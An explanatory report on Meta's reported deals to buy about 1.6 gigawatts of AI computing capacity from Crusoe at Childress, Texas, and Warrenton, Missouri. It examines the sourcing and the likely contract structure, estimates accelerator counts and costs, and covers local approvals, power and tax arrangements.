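# Meta's 1.6-gigawatt AI computing deals with Crusoe in Texas and Missouri

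## What did Meta agree to buy from Crusoe, and how is it known?

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has contracted to buy about 1.6 gigawatts of AI computing capacity from Crusoe, an American company that builds and runs data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Strikes New AI Computing Deals With Data Center Firm Crusoe* (June 18, 2026). The article relies on anonymous sources. The capacity is to come from sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. The price and delivery dates are undisclosed.

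The industry measures a data center's capacity by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Verdict, a business news site that summarized the Bloomberg report, said one gigawatt can supply up to 750,000 US households at once. At that rate, 1.6 GW could supply up to 1.2 million. Power capacity alone doesn't show how many machines a site has or how fast they are. In an AI data center, most of the power goes to AI accelerators, which are chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the calculations that train and run AI models.

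Meta is a hyperscaler, a company that runs computing at the largest scale, like Google and Microsoft. Hyperscalers build their own data centers but also buy from outside companies. Some of these are data-center developers, which secure land and power, put up the buildings and lease them out. Others are neoclouds, newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI accelerators they have bought and installed. Crusoe began in 2018 as a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, according to Channel Insider's *Crusoe Eyes IPO as AI Infrastructure Providers Seek More Capital*. It now builds large campuses for hyperscalers and also rents out computing through a service called Crusoe Cloud. Because Crusoe does both, it takes some work to establish what Meta is buying.

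### The evidence for the deals

Bloomberg Law's sources described Meta as "under contract to buy computing capacity" at the two sites. That is firmer than saying Meta was in negotiations, although the sources asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. The size of the contracts is somewhat less well attested than their existence, because only "some of the people" gave the 1.6 GW figure, as a rough total for both sites.

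The story spread quickly, and a dozen versions can now be found in several languages, but they are not independent confirmations. The Russian article *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026) drew on the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, whose own headline described the deal as reported. The Ukrainian article *Meta уклала нові угоди з Crusoe для масштабного розширення потужностей ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) took the news from another Ukrainian site, which had taken it from Bloomberg. The InternetUA article adds that representatives of both companies declined to comment. Industry directories also rely on the Bloomberg report. In Baxtel's *Crusoe*, the Childress entry cites only Bloomberg for Meta's connection to the campus.

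Crusoe's own statements are a better check because the company made them independently of the leak. On June 9, nine days before the Bloomberg report, Crusoe (2026) announced that it had contracted 4.9 GW of AI infrastructure. This consisted of capacity for Crusoe Cloud and five campuses for hyperscale clients: two at Abilene, Texas, two elsewhere in Texas, and one in Missouri. Crusoe named Oracle and Microsoft as the customers at Abilene, but didn't name the customers or towns for the other three campuses.

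In a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, *报道：Meta与Crusoe签署AI算力协议，锁定约1.6吉瓦数据中心容量*, 杨 adds that Crusoe had already described the two sites as having contracted tenants. The June 9 announcement supports this only if its unnamed campuses are matched to the towns. The Missouri match is easy because Crusoe listed only one campus there, but it listed two in Texas. 杨 also lists a Crusoe site near Amarillo under contract to Google, and if that is one of the two Texas campuses, Childress is presumably the other.

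Meta's reported 1.6 GW is also compatible with Crusoe's 4.9 GW total. The two Abilene campuses account for 1.2 GW and 0.9 GW, which leaves 2.8 GW for the three remaining campuses and Crusoe Cloud together. This is a weak test, because it could have exposed a figure that was far too large but can't show that the tenant is Meta rather than another company.

Crusoe came closest to a public confirmation on July 15, when it announced a 1 GW campus at Childress with Lancium, the energy company that owns the land. Crusoe (2026) described the customer only as "a leading hyperscale technology company." That description fits Meta but also several of its rivals, so identifying Meta as the customer still depends on Bloomberg's sources.

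The Next Web's *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* noted at the time that the figures came from people familiar with the arrangements and that there was no official announcement. As of early December 2026, no confirmation from either company has come to light, nor has a price or a delivery date.

As a listed company, Meta has to disclose its large future obligations in quarterly filings to the US securities regulator, and these obligations have grown very fast. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's first-quarter accounts, put leases that had not yet started at $182.88 billion on March 31. By June 30 the figure was $278.99 billion, according to BTW Media, and Meta signed about $68 billion of further data-center leases in July. *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), a Chinese report by 金融界 on the third-quarter filing, put the figure at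 $355.7 billion on September 30.

These sums may well include a contract with Crusoe, but they are totals for all of Meta, so a price for Childress or Warrenton can't be calculated from them. The leases signed in July are more likely to be other deals, even though Crusoe announced the Childress campus that month, because Bloomberg's sources said Meta was already under contract by mid-June.

Crusoe is privately held and does not publish accounts of this kind. In August 2026, Channel Insider reported that the company was considering a stock-market listing. A prospectus would probably have to describe Crusoe's largest contracts, and it might be the first document to disclose the terms of its agreement with Meta.

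The table sorts the terms by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Term | What is public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Meta | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg Law |
| Sites | Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri | The same unnamed people |
| Combined capacity | Roughly 1.6 GW | Some of those people |
| A hyperscale customer at Childress | Yes, without a name | Crusoe, on the record |
| A hyperscale customer in Missouri | Yes, without a name or a town | Crusoe, on the record |
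| Meta's share of each site | No public figure | None |
| Price | Undisclosed | None |
| Delivery dates | Undisclosed | None |
| Who supplies the AI accelerators | No public statement | None |

### A powered building or a cloud service

The last row of the table matters most for understanding the deals. "Computing capacity" can refer to two quite different purchases.

In the first arrangement, Meta leases a powered building. Crusoe provides and maintains the structure, electricity and cooling. Meta buys the accelerators, has them installed and runs its own software on them. In the second, Meta buys a cloud service. Crusoe (or whoever finances the equipment) buys the accelerators as well, and Meta pays to use the working machines.

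A cloud contract would cost Meta much more than a building lease for the same number of gigawatts, because the cloud price includes the chips. Chips go out of date much sooner than buildings do. Under a lease, Meta would bear the loss from outdated chips, while under a cloud contract the supplier would bear at least part of it, depending on how long Meta had committed to pay.

Bloomberg's wording suggests a cloud service, at least on a first reading. Meta is to get "AI computing power" and "buy computing capacity", which is not how people usually describe renting a building. Bloomberg Government's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) also used "computing power" to describe what Meta would get in an agreement worth up to $14.2 billion. That was plainly a cloud deal, since CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said it would give Meta access to Nvidia's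 GB300 systems.

However, the CoreWeave deal came with a dollar value and a named model of machine. The leaked details of the Crusoe deals were an amount of electrical power and two locations, which is how developers and their tenants describe buildings.

Crusoe's statements suggest that Meta is leasing data centers rather than buying cloud services. In its June announcement, Crusoe kept its data-center projects separate from Crusoe Cloud and included the Missouri campus and two unnamed Texas campuses among the projects. If Childress and Warrenton are two of those three, Crusoe does not count them as part of its cloud business. In its July announcement, Crusoe called the Childress data center "purpose-built" for its customer and wrote that the site would "support the deployment" of hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A landlord might naturally write this about a tenant's equipment, but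 the wording is not conclusive because a cloud company could write it about its own.

The strongest reason to expect a lease is what Crusoe did at Abilene, its best-known campus. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), from the investors' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, described the first phase there as "100% long-term leased" to a single hyperscale tenant. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Obtains $2.3B for Data Center Project* identified the tenant as Oracle and the project as build-to-suit, meaning that the developer builds for one customer, who takes a long lease. Crusoe designs, develops and operates the buildings. According to Sacra's *Crusoe as hyperscaler capacity wholesaler*, Oracle brings in the racks of computers and the cloud software, and OpenAI uses the result. Crusoe operates Abilene without supplying the computers, so the July statement that it will operate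 the Childress data center does not make Childress a cloud deal.

Crusoe said in July that Childress would follow the Abilene model, in which Lancium owns the land and secures the power while Crusoe builds and runs the data center. That model does not cover the terms between Crusoe and its customer. A lease at Childress is likely, since Abilene is leased and companies tend to repeat arrangements that have worked, but Crusoe has not publicly promised one.

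Some secondary accounts describe the deals as leases without qualification. The Next Web cited them as an example of "leasing capacity from developers", and Data Center Map, an industry directory, filed the Warrenton news under the heading "Lease". That is a reasonable reading of the few sentences available, but neither outlet gives any basis for it beyond the June report, and the directory's own entry refers to "compute capacity".

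Meta's accounts could in principle show whether it agreed to a plain building lease or an ordinary cloud contract, because the company reports leases that have not begun separately from its other binding contracts. According to 金融界, those other contracts totaled $454.5 billion on September 30, and many were for computing from outside cloud companies. The separate totals don't help without a breakdown by supplier, and even a breakdown might leave some doubt, because accounting rules can treat a contract for machines reserved for one customer as a lease.

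Meta more likely agreed to lease powered buildings than to rent finished machines, but no public information settles the question. It may also have agreed to both, filling some halls with its own machines and renting finished ones in others.

### Contracted capacity and running capacity

Meta cannot yet use the 1.6 GW. It is contracted capacity, meaning that a customer has signed for it, whether or not anyone has built it. Early coverage made this easy to miss by describing the sites as if they were already running. Bloomberg Law wrote of "operations" located in the two towns, and The Next Web wrote of two new sites that "add" 1.6 GW to Meta's build-out.

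Nine days before the report, Crusoe described the campuses beyond Abilene as being in various stages of site work and construction. In mid-July, a month after the report, Crusoe still expected to begin building the Childress data center in the third quarter. Baxtel dates the start of the first of three buildings there to July and lists its target completion date as February 2028.

Warrenton appears to be further from completion. Crusoe received a conditional use permit, a local approval of the land use, for the site in January 2026, according to Data Center Map. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-center projects, still lists the second building there as planned and expects it to operate in 2029. These third-party dates concern the buildings. Neither company has disclosed when Meta is to receive its first megawatt from either site.

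## How much computing is 1.6 gigawatts, and what might it cost?

Only part of the electricity a data center draws, called the IT load, reaches its computing equipment. Cooling uses some of the rest, and transformers and backup batteries lose a little more as heat. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by its IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, a site draws 1.2 MW for every megawatt of IT load.

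No public account of the deals specifies whether the 1.6 GW is total power or IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, 1.6 GW of total power would leave 1.33 GW for computing, while 1.6 GW of IT load would need about 1.9 GW in total.

Neither Childress nor Warrenton has a public PUE, but two other Crusoe projects give a rough idea. Converge Digest described Crusoe's second Abilene campus, which is for Microsoft, as having 900 MW of power and two buildings with up to 336 MW of IT load each. The ratio is 900 ÷ 672, or 1.34. The true PUE should be lower, because the 900 MW is the capacity of an on-site power plant, which probably includes some spare generation. For a campus near Amarillo that Crusoe developed and Google now controls, The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) cited a county tax agreement that allows for four buildings, each with four 25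 MW data halls, drawing up to 530 MW in total. That ratio is 530 ÷ 400, or 1.33, and the 530 MW is also an upper limit.

A ratio of total power to IT power between 1.2 and 1.34 therefore seems reasonable. If the 1.6 GW is total power, the IT load would then be between 1.19 and 1.33 GW.

### From power to accelerators

The next step is to divide by the power that each accelerator needs, including its share of the processors, network switches and storage around it. The first Abilene campus was designed for up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200s in each of its eight buildings, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe on financing the campus. The campus has 1.2 GW, which averages 150 MW per building, or 3 kilowatts (kW) per GB200. The 50,000 must be chips and not racks, because a rack holding dozens of accelerators could not run on 3 kW.

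The 3 kW per chip is a share of total power, so it already includes cooling. The IT load per chip is 2.2 to 2.5 kW, depending on the PUE. Dividing 1.33 GW by 2.5 kW gives about 530,000 accelerators, as does dividing 1.19 GW by 2.2 kW, apart from rounding. If the 1.6 GW is all IT load, the count rises to between 640,000 and 710,000.

The GB200 will be an old design by the time the buildings are finished in 2028 or later. Nvidia's newer accelerators generally draw more power each, so the same building can power fewer of them. At an assumed 4 kW of total power per chip, 1.6 GW would run 400,000 chips.

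Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them can provide as much computing. The research organization Epoch AI therefore measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. One H100 performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that Microsoft's two buildings, filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, will provide 1.48 million H100-equivalents from 672 MW of IT load, or about 2,200 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Muskogee OK* (2026) projects 198,000 from 153 MW at a smaller site in Oklahoma, or about 1,300 per megawatt. The most likely reason for the gap is that Muskogee uses an older generation of chips.

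| | If 1.6 GW is total power | If 1.6 GW is IT load |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 1.19–1.33 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Accelerators at 3 kW of total power each | 530,000 | 640,000–710,000 |
| Accelerators at 4 kW of total power each | 400,000 | 480,000–540,000 |
| H100-equivalents at the Muskogee rate | 1.5–1.7 million | 2.1 million |
| H100-equivalents at the Abilene (Rubin) rate | 2.6–2.9 million | 3.5 million |

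Meta's choice of chip affects the amount of computing more than the PUE does. Going from the Muskogee rate to the Abilene rate adds 70%, while lowering the PUE from 1.34 to 1.2 adds 12%. The chips in 2028 are more likely to be Rubin or something newer, which would give the two sites 2.6 million H100-equivalents or more.

Crusoe promised room for "hundreds of thousands" of accelerators at Childress alone. One gigawatt would power about 330,000 at 3 kW each, or 250,000 at 4 kW. Crusoe's phrase is consistent with this estimate but too broad to confirm it, since it would also fit 200,000 accelerators at 5 kW or 900,000 at little more than 1 kW.

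### The comparison with homes

Press reports compared the 1.6 gigawatts with the power used by up to 1.2 million US homes, a comparison 杨 repeated. For 1.2 million homes, that is an average of 1.33 kW each, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

The average US household used about 10,800 kWh in 2022, according to federal statistics, or 1.23 kW on average. At that rate, 1.6 GW would match the use of 1.3 million homes, so the press figure is sound, if slightly low. Fortune (2026), however, equated 7.5 GW of gas plants for Meta's Louisiana campus with more than 5 million homes, which would make 1.6 GW equivalent to about 1.1 million.

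These figures are all averages. Homes use far more than 1.3 kW each on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running, and a data center rarely draws its full capacity every hour of the year. If the two sites ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 14 billion kWh.

### Do the two sites add up?

Crusoe puts Childress at 1 GW, which leaves 0.6 GW of Meta's total for Warrenton. But the tracker Cleanview lists 450 MW for one of Warrenton's two main buildings, and Data Center Map's *Crusoe Warrenton Campus* lists each building at 805,000 square feet. If the second building also has 450 MW, Warrenton would have 0.9 GW and the two sites would total 1.9 GW, which is 0.3 GW more than Bloomberg's sources reported.

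No public document explains the difference, so everything that follows is inference.

The 1.9 GW and 1.6 GW figures may measure different things. If 1.9 GW is the total power of both sites and their PUE is 1.2, the IT load is 1.58 GW, close to Meta's reported figure. But this match depends on the choice of PUE. At 1.34, the IT load would be 1.4 GW. The explanation also requires the Warrenton buildings to draw 450 MW each, while the three at Childress average 333 MW. Baxtel lists the first Childress building at about 806,000 square feet, nearly the same size as each Warrenton building. Crusoe could fit them out differently, but there is no obvious reason it would.

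Meta may not be taking all of the space. All of Warrenton (0.9 GW) and two of the three Childress buildings (0.67 GW) would make 1.57 GW. But Crusoe described the Childress data center as built for one hyperscale company, which seems inconsistent with leaving a third of it to another company. If Meta took all of Childress instead, it would need one Warrenton building and a third of the other to reach 1.6 GW, which would be an awkward way to divide the site.

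The simplest explanation is that 450 MW is an estimate and is too high. Data Center Map says that Warrenton's capacity has not been released. Cleanview's figure is exactly half of the 900 MW at Microsoft's Abilene campus, which also has two large buildings, so Cleanview may have based its figure on that campus. Without that figure, there is no conflict. Five equal buildings sharing 1.6 GW would have 320 MW each, or 0.96 GW at Childress and 0.64 GW at Warrenton. The Childress total fits Crusoe's rounded 1 GW without any assumption about PUE or partial leasing.

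Floor area can't settle the matter, because Crusoe's buildings vary widely in power per square foot. *Abilene Building 9* (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, 2025), a state construction filing, lists that building at 738,382 square feet. It is one of two buildings for Microsoft, each with up to 336 MW of IT load, or about 455 watts per square foot. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) puts Google's six-building campus at about 1 GW of IT capacity in 4.2 million square feet, or roughly 240 watts per square foot. At these densities, Warrenton's two buildings would have an IT load between 0.38 and 0.73 GW.

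Crusoe's company-wide total offers another loose check. Crusoe (2026) had 4.9 GW under contract in June, including 2.8 GW outside the Abilene campuses. If Google's campus of about 1 GW is one of the unnamed Texas sites and Meta's share is 1.6 GW, 0.2 GW is left for Crusoe Cloud. If Childress and Warrenton total 1.9 GW instead, Google and Meta together would need 2.9 GW, which exceeds the 2.8 GW before counting any cloud capacity. This slightly favors the lower figure for Warrenton. The evidence is weak because a 0.1 GW difference is well within the rounding, and because Google's gigawatt is IT load, whereas Crusoe counted Microsoft's campus by total power.

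### The 1.4 GW figure for Childress

ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026) describes the Childress campus as one gigawatt, but the web address of the Data Center Dynamics report it cites contains "14gw". This presumably means 1.4 GW, since web addresses usually drop the decimal point.

The 1 GW figure seems to describe the grid connection rather than IT load. Crusoe called it "grid-connected capacity", and Baxtel lists a 1 GW grid connection approved by ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid. If the figure were IT load, both numbers could be right, because three buildings like those at Microsoft's Abilene campus would have 3 × 336 MW, or 1.0 GW, of IT load and 3 × 450 MW, or 1.35 GW, of total power.

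A campus can use more power than its grid connection supplies if it generates some on site. Google's campus has only 525 MW of approved grid load for its planned 1 GW of computing, according to Trinetti, and a proposed 933 MW gas plant could supply much of the rest. At Childress, Crusoe has announced only solar power and energy storage behind the meter (on the customer's side of the utility's meter). To raise the campus's dependable power from 1 GW to 1.35 GW, these would have to deliver 350 MW through the night and through cloudy weeks. That would take a very large installation, and Crusoe has not said how large its installation would be.

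The 1.4 GW figure may be a mistake or come from an early draft. If it measures the same thing as Meta's 1.6 GW total, it would leave only 0.2 GW for Warrenton. Until a document supports 1.4 GW, 1 GW is the better figure for Childress.

### The cost of buildings and power

Published costs for comparable projects give a rough estimate of what 1.6 GW would cost to build. Husch Blackwell described a $15 billion joint venture to fund the 1.2 GW at Crusoe's first Abilene campus, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.6 GW would cost $20 billion.

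An estimate for Childress itself is close to this. Baxtel's *Lancium* lists a plan by Lancium, the landowner, for up to ten data centers there at $4 billion each, or about $13.3 million per megawatt. At that rate, 1.6 GW would cost $21.3 billion. The plan covers Lancium's whole property, so it isn't a budget for the Crusoe buildings.

Texas construction filings are more recent and more specific, but less consistent. Developers must register large projects with the state and estimate their cost. The filings for Microsoft's Abilene campus list $6.3 billion for Building 9. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Abilene Building 10* (2025) lists the same amount for Building 10, and the department's *Abilene Campus Core Building* (2025) lists $180 million for a shared central building. The total is $12.78 billion for 900 MW, or $14.2 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.6 GW would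 cost $22.7 billion.

The costs in the Childress filings are much lower. Zabalist's *Texas Data Center Construction Projects* (2026), a compilation of the state's records, lists the three buildings there at $2.4 billion each. If the two Warrenton buildings cost the same, all five would cost $12 billion.

| Building | Floor area (square feet) | Estimated cost in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene Buildings 9 and 10, for Microsoft | 738,382 each | $6.3 billion each |
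| Childress, Building 1 of 3 | About 806,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Building 6 at Google's campus | 805,380 | $500 million |

The Google building, listed in another filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, is bigger than either of Microsoft's but has an estimate less than a twelfth as high. Differences in power density can explain only some of that gap, and the developers are almost certainly including different things in their estimates. Both Microsoft filings are labeled "core and shell", which normally means a building without its interior equipment, but $6.3 billion is far too much for a single-story shell and probably includes electrical and cooling systems. The $500 million for Google's building may well leave them out. Lancium is providing the power infrastructure at Childress, so the $2.4 billion may not include that either.

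The $12 billion from the Childress filings is therefore best treated as a minimum. For buildings complete with power and cooling, $20 billion to $23 billion is more realistic. These figures all assume that Meta's 1.6 GW is total power. If it is IT load, the sites need more power and cooling, and the rate from Microsoft's campus becomes $12.78 billion ÷ 0.672 GW, or $19 billion per gigawatt of IT load, which raises the estimate to about $30 billion.

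### The cost with chips

Epoch AI's estimate of $25.5 billion for Microsoft's Abilene campus is the most useful figure for a cost that includes the computers. Epoch AI calls this the capital cost and doesn't break it down, but it presumably includes chips, since it is twice the building cost in the state filings. Dividing it by 672 MW of IT load gives $37.9 billion per gigawatt.

If 1.6 GW is total power, the two sites have 1.19 to 1.33 GW of IT load and would cost $45 billion to $51 billion to build and equip. If 1.6 GW is IT load, the cost is about $61 billion.

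Epoch AI's figure for Muskogee, $5.8 billion for 153 MW, also comes to $37.9 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI most likely applied one standard rate to both sites, since two sites that get such different amounts of computing from a megawatt are unlikely to cost exactly the same per megawatt by chance. The Muskogee figure therefore probably doesn't confirm the other estimate.

The rate may be too low. Subtracting the $12.78 billion in the filings from Epoch AI's $25.5 billion leaves only half the money for chips and other computing equipment, which usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data center. Either the filings' figure for the buildings is too high or Epoch AI's total is too low. If the total is too low, equipping Meta's 1.6 GW would cost more than the estimate above.

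### Why neither estimate is the contract price

These sums approximate the cost of creating the capacity. Meta's contract with Crusoe sets what Meta pays to use it, and neither company has disclosed how many years the contract runs.

Under a building lease, the more likely arrangement, Meta would pay rent that covers Crusoe's construction and borrowing costs and leaves a profit. If, for illustration, the buildings cost $20 billion and the annual rent were a tenth of that, Meta would pay $20 billion over 10 years or $30 billion over 15 for the same buildings. Electricity could add about $700 million a year, assuming both sites ran at full power at 5 cents per kWh. Meta's spending on chips would not appear in its contract with Crusoe.

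Meta could pay less than the $45 billion to $61 billion even under a cloud contract, which would include the chips. If Meta signed for only four or five years, Crusoe could expect to rent the buildings and aging machines to someone else afterwards, so it would not need to recover its whole investment from Meta.

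## What is being built at Childress and Warrenton?

Crusoe plans very large, single-story data centers at both sites, three at Childress and two at Warrenton. Childress County, at the southeastern edge of the Texas Panhandle, has fewer than 7,000 people, and almost all public information about the campus there comes from Crusoe or from industry trackers. Warrenton is a county seat in Missouri, about an hour's drive west of St. Louis. Its elected board had to vote in public on the site plan and the tax terms, so local newspapers have reported details that Crusoe has not announced, including a date for installing the first computers.

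### Lancium's land and Crusoe's buildings

The Childress campus covers 270 acres of Lancium's land. Crusoe will build and run the data center. Besides securing the grid connection, Lancium will manage the site's energy supply, according to Crusoe's July announcement.

Lancium, based in The Woodlands near Houston, has raised $1.25 billion since its founding in 2017, according to EnergyCapitalHTX's *Woodlands-based Lancium teams up on West Texas data center campus*, and in 2025 it arranged $600 million of debt to develop campuses. (Childress is about 100 miles northwest of Wichita Falls, although the article places it to the east.) Getting permission to draw a gigawatt from the grid can take years. If Lancium does that work in advance, Crusoe can offer a customer a site where construction can start within months.

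It is less clear who will own the buildings. Baxtel lists the site as leased from Lancium and says Crusoe does not own the building. If so, Crusoe would rent it from Lancium and lease it to its own customer. But the listing may be loosely worded, since a developer can rent land and still own the buildings on it.

Crusoe did not name that customer, so Meta's connection to Childress still rests on the June report's anonymous sources. IREN, a former Bitcoin miner, is separately building AI data centers for Microsoft at Childress. Its campus is a little over a mile from Crusoe's, and news about "the Childress data center" can refer to either one.

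### Power and cooling at Childress

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has fully approved the site's 1 GW connection, according to Data Center Map's *Crusoe Childress Campus*. The local utility is AEP Texas. Such approval means engineers have studied whether the grid can carry the load, but the lines and transformers may not be in place yet.

Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, sets rules for customers this large. A developer requesting 75 MW or more for a site must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land, and disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in Texas. These rules are meant to weed out speculative projects, because developers often apply for power in several places and build in only one.

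The law also requires any large site that connects after 2025 to be able to cut its consumption when the grid is so short of power that ERCOT orders blackouts. Childress will connect after that date, so its customer has to plan for occasional hours without grid power. Large customers must also contribute to the cost of connecting them, but the law leaves the details to the state's utility commission. The amount Lancium or Crusoe will pay toward the Childress connection is not public.

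The solar power that Crusoe plans behind the meter can't be large if it has to fit on the 270-acre site. Solar farms need roughly 5 to 10 acres per megawatt. Three buildings of about 806,000 square feet each would cover 55 acres, and panels on all of the remaining 215 acres would produce between 20 and 43 MW in full sun. That is at most about 4% of the grid connection's capacity, and the panels would produce nothing at night. Lancium could put panels on neighboring land, since its plan for up to ten data centers suggests that it controls more than the 270 acres. Childress will still run mainly on grid power unless Crusoe adds a gas plant, which it has not announced.

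The energy storage Crusoe also plans could be more useful than the panels. Batteries can keep machines running through a short interruption, smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of accelerators start or stop together, and supply the site for a few hours when power is scarce and expensive. Running the whole campus for four hours would take 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, which would be among the largest battery installations in the world, so a smaller system that covers part of the load is more likely.

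Crusoe plans a closed-loop cooling system that does not evaporate water. Liquid absorbs heat from the chips, releases it to the outside air through coolers, and flows back to the chips. Many data centers instead cool by evaporating water, which they must continuously replace. A closed loop needs a lot of water for the initial fill but fairly little afterward. However, it uses more electricity, especially during a Panhandle summer, because fans and chillers have to provide the cooling that evaporation otherwise would.

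### Building filings and local taxes in Texas

Texas collects its construction filings to check that building designs are accessible to people with disabilities. Baxtel reports that Crusoe registered the three Childress buildings in September 2026 under the name Project Hyper, and credits the design to the architecture firm HKS. These registrations are official records but not construction permits, and their dates and costs are estimates.

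The construction dates are especially uncertain. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a building near Claude, Texas, that is almost exactly the size of the first one at Childress. Its construction is listed as starting in April 2026 and finishing in May 2027, a little over 13 months later, which is plausible for a fast builder. But The Energy Mag found state records for another building of the same size near Claude with a start on May 25 and completion on August 1. Ten weeks is too short to build 805,000 square feet of data center, so one of those dates is presumably wrong or refers to only part of the work. Baxtel's target of February 2028 for the first Childress building allows 19 months from the start of construction.

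In newer filings, from the fall of 2026, Crusoe registered two buildings at Jayton, in Kent County, with a combined estimate of $4.8 billion. Udinmwen (2026), in *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus*, raised the possibility that Meta would lease that capacity too, and put AI investment in the region at $12 billion. Bloomberg's sources named only Childress and Warrenton, so a Meta lease at Jayton is speculation for now. The $12 billion is apparently the total for the two Jayton buildings and the three at Childress, each estimated at $2.4 billion. Because the estimate is identical in both counties, it looks like a standard entry rather than the budget of a particular building.

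No tax agreement for the Childress campus is publicly known. Crusoe may well have sought one, because Texas counties can reduce property taxes on new projects for up to ten years, and Crusoe's campus near Amarillo, now controlled by Google, has a county tax agreement. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a developer outside city limits can often proceed without the kind of public vote that Crusoe needed in Missouri. This is probably one reason so little is known about local opinion at Childress.

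Crusoe and Lancium have promised to invest in local water systems and to support housing, education and emergency services, but they have not given amounts. Housing is likely to be the first problem, because the companies expect thousands of construction jobs in a county of fewer than 7,000 people. They expect just over 100 permanent jobs after that.

### The plan for Warrenton

The Missouri site is on Northwest Service Road, near Interstate 70, and has no connection with Warrenton, Virginia. At least one directory page, *Crusoe Cloud*, gives the correct Missouri address but wrongly describes the project as part of Northern Virginia's data-center corridor.

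Besides the two data centers, Crusoe plans a 40,000-square-foot administration building, according to Data Center Map. The plan also includes a switchyard, where power arrives from high-voltage transmission lines, and a substation, which reduces the voltage to a level the site can use. If all three buildings are single-story, they would cover about 38 acres, or 11% of the land, leaving room for electrical and cooling equipment and a wide strip between the buildings and the neighbors.

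Warrenton's planning commission voted on the project on January 8, 2026, and the Board of Aldermen, the city's elected council, approved it less than two weeks later, on January 20. Schlinkmann (2026) reported in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that the aldermen voted 6–0 for a complex on 337 acres, at a time when developers elsewhere in the St. Louis area were struggling to get data centers approved.

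The approval requires Crusoe to plant trees to screen the site, use shorter light poles, and keep within noise limits. These conditions matter more than they would in a city with detailed rules for data centers, because Warrenton was still writing its own. St. Louis Magazine's *Rural Missouri is quickly becoming a new battleground over data center development* reported that the aldermen had postponed changes to the city code to look further into noise, fuel storage for generators, and monitoring of air pollution. The postponement seems to have happened in January as well, since the magazine places it in the same month as a late-January town hall meeting in neighboring Montgomery County. The aldermen therefore approved Crusoe's project before they had settled the general rules on generators and air quality.

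### The tax agreement and the first date for equipment

The second important vote was closer. In April, the aldermen voted 4–2 to give Crusoe a 75% reduction in personal property tax, which in Missouri covers equipment such as servers. Christine Wait and Roger Romaker voted against it, according to the Warren County Record (2026).

The reduction works through Chapter 100 of Missouri's statutes. The city issues bonds, becomes the legal owner of the equipment, and leases it back to the company. City property is exempt from property tax, so the company owes only the payments it has agreed to make, in this case a quarter of the usual amount. Companies normally buy the bonds themselves, so the city isn't borrowing from the public and doesn't have to repay anyone if the project fails.

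Under the agreement, Crusoe is to begin installing servers and processors in spring 2027 and expects to turn the equipment over to the city before January 1, 2028. The city receives only legal title, and the machines stay where they are. Missouri taxes equipment according to who owns it on January 1, so if Crusoe transfers the equipment during 2028 instead, it pays the full tax for that year and the reduction starts in 2029.

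Spring 2027 is the closest thing to a delivery date reported for either site. The plan dates from April 2026, two months before the Bloomberg report, and Crusoe may have changed it since. The terms also allow for a year's delay, which suggests that the negotiators did not regard the date as certain.

The estimated cost of the equipment is $8.366 billion, and Crusoe expects to spend about $8.25 billion every six years to replace it. If Warrenton has 0.6 GW of total power, with roughly 0.45 to 0.5 GW of that for computing, the equipment would cost $17 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt of IT load. That is low for a site full of the newest accelerators. The estimate may cover only a first phase, or the planners may have used cautious prices.

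The Warren County Record gives the bond limit as $85 billion, ten times the cost of the initial equipment. That would pay for the first set and nine replacements, or more than 50 years of purchases. The newspaper may have lost a decimal point, since $8.5 billion would match the cost of the initial equipment, but that limit would leave nothing for replacements. Or the city may have chosen a very high limit so that it would never have to approve another one.

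The agreement also gives some evidence about what Meta is buying. The Warren County Record says Crusoe will install the servers and later replace them. If Crusoe is buying them for itself, Meta's contract at Warrenton looks more like a cloud service than a lease of an empty, powered building. This is the best public evidence so far for a cloud contract, and it makes Abilene, where Oracle supplies the computers, a less reliable guide to the Warrenton deal.

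A tax agreement in Crusoe's name leaves open which company is paying for the chips. The agreement has to name a company, and a developer can sign for equipment that its tenant will eventually own, especially when the tenant wants to stay anonymous. In April nobody had publicly linked Meta to Warrenton, and an agreement in Crusoe's name would have kept it that way whether Crusoe or Meta was paying.

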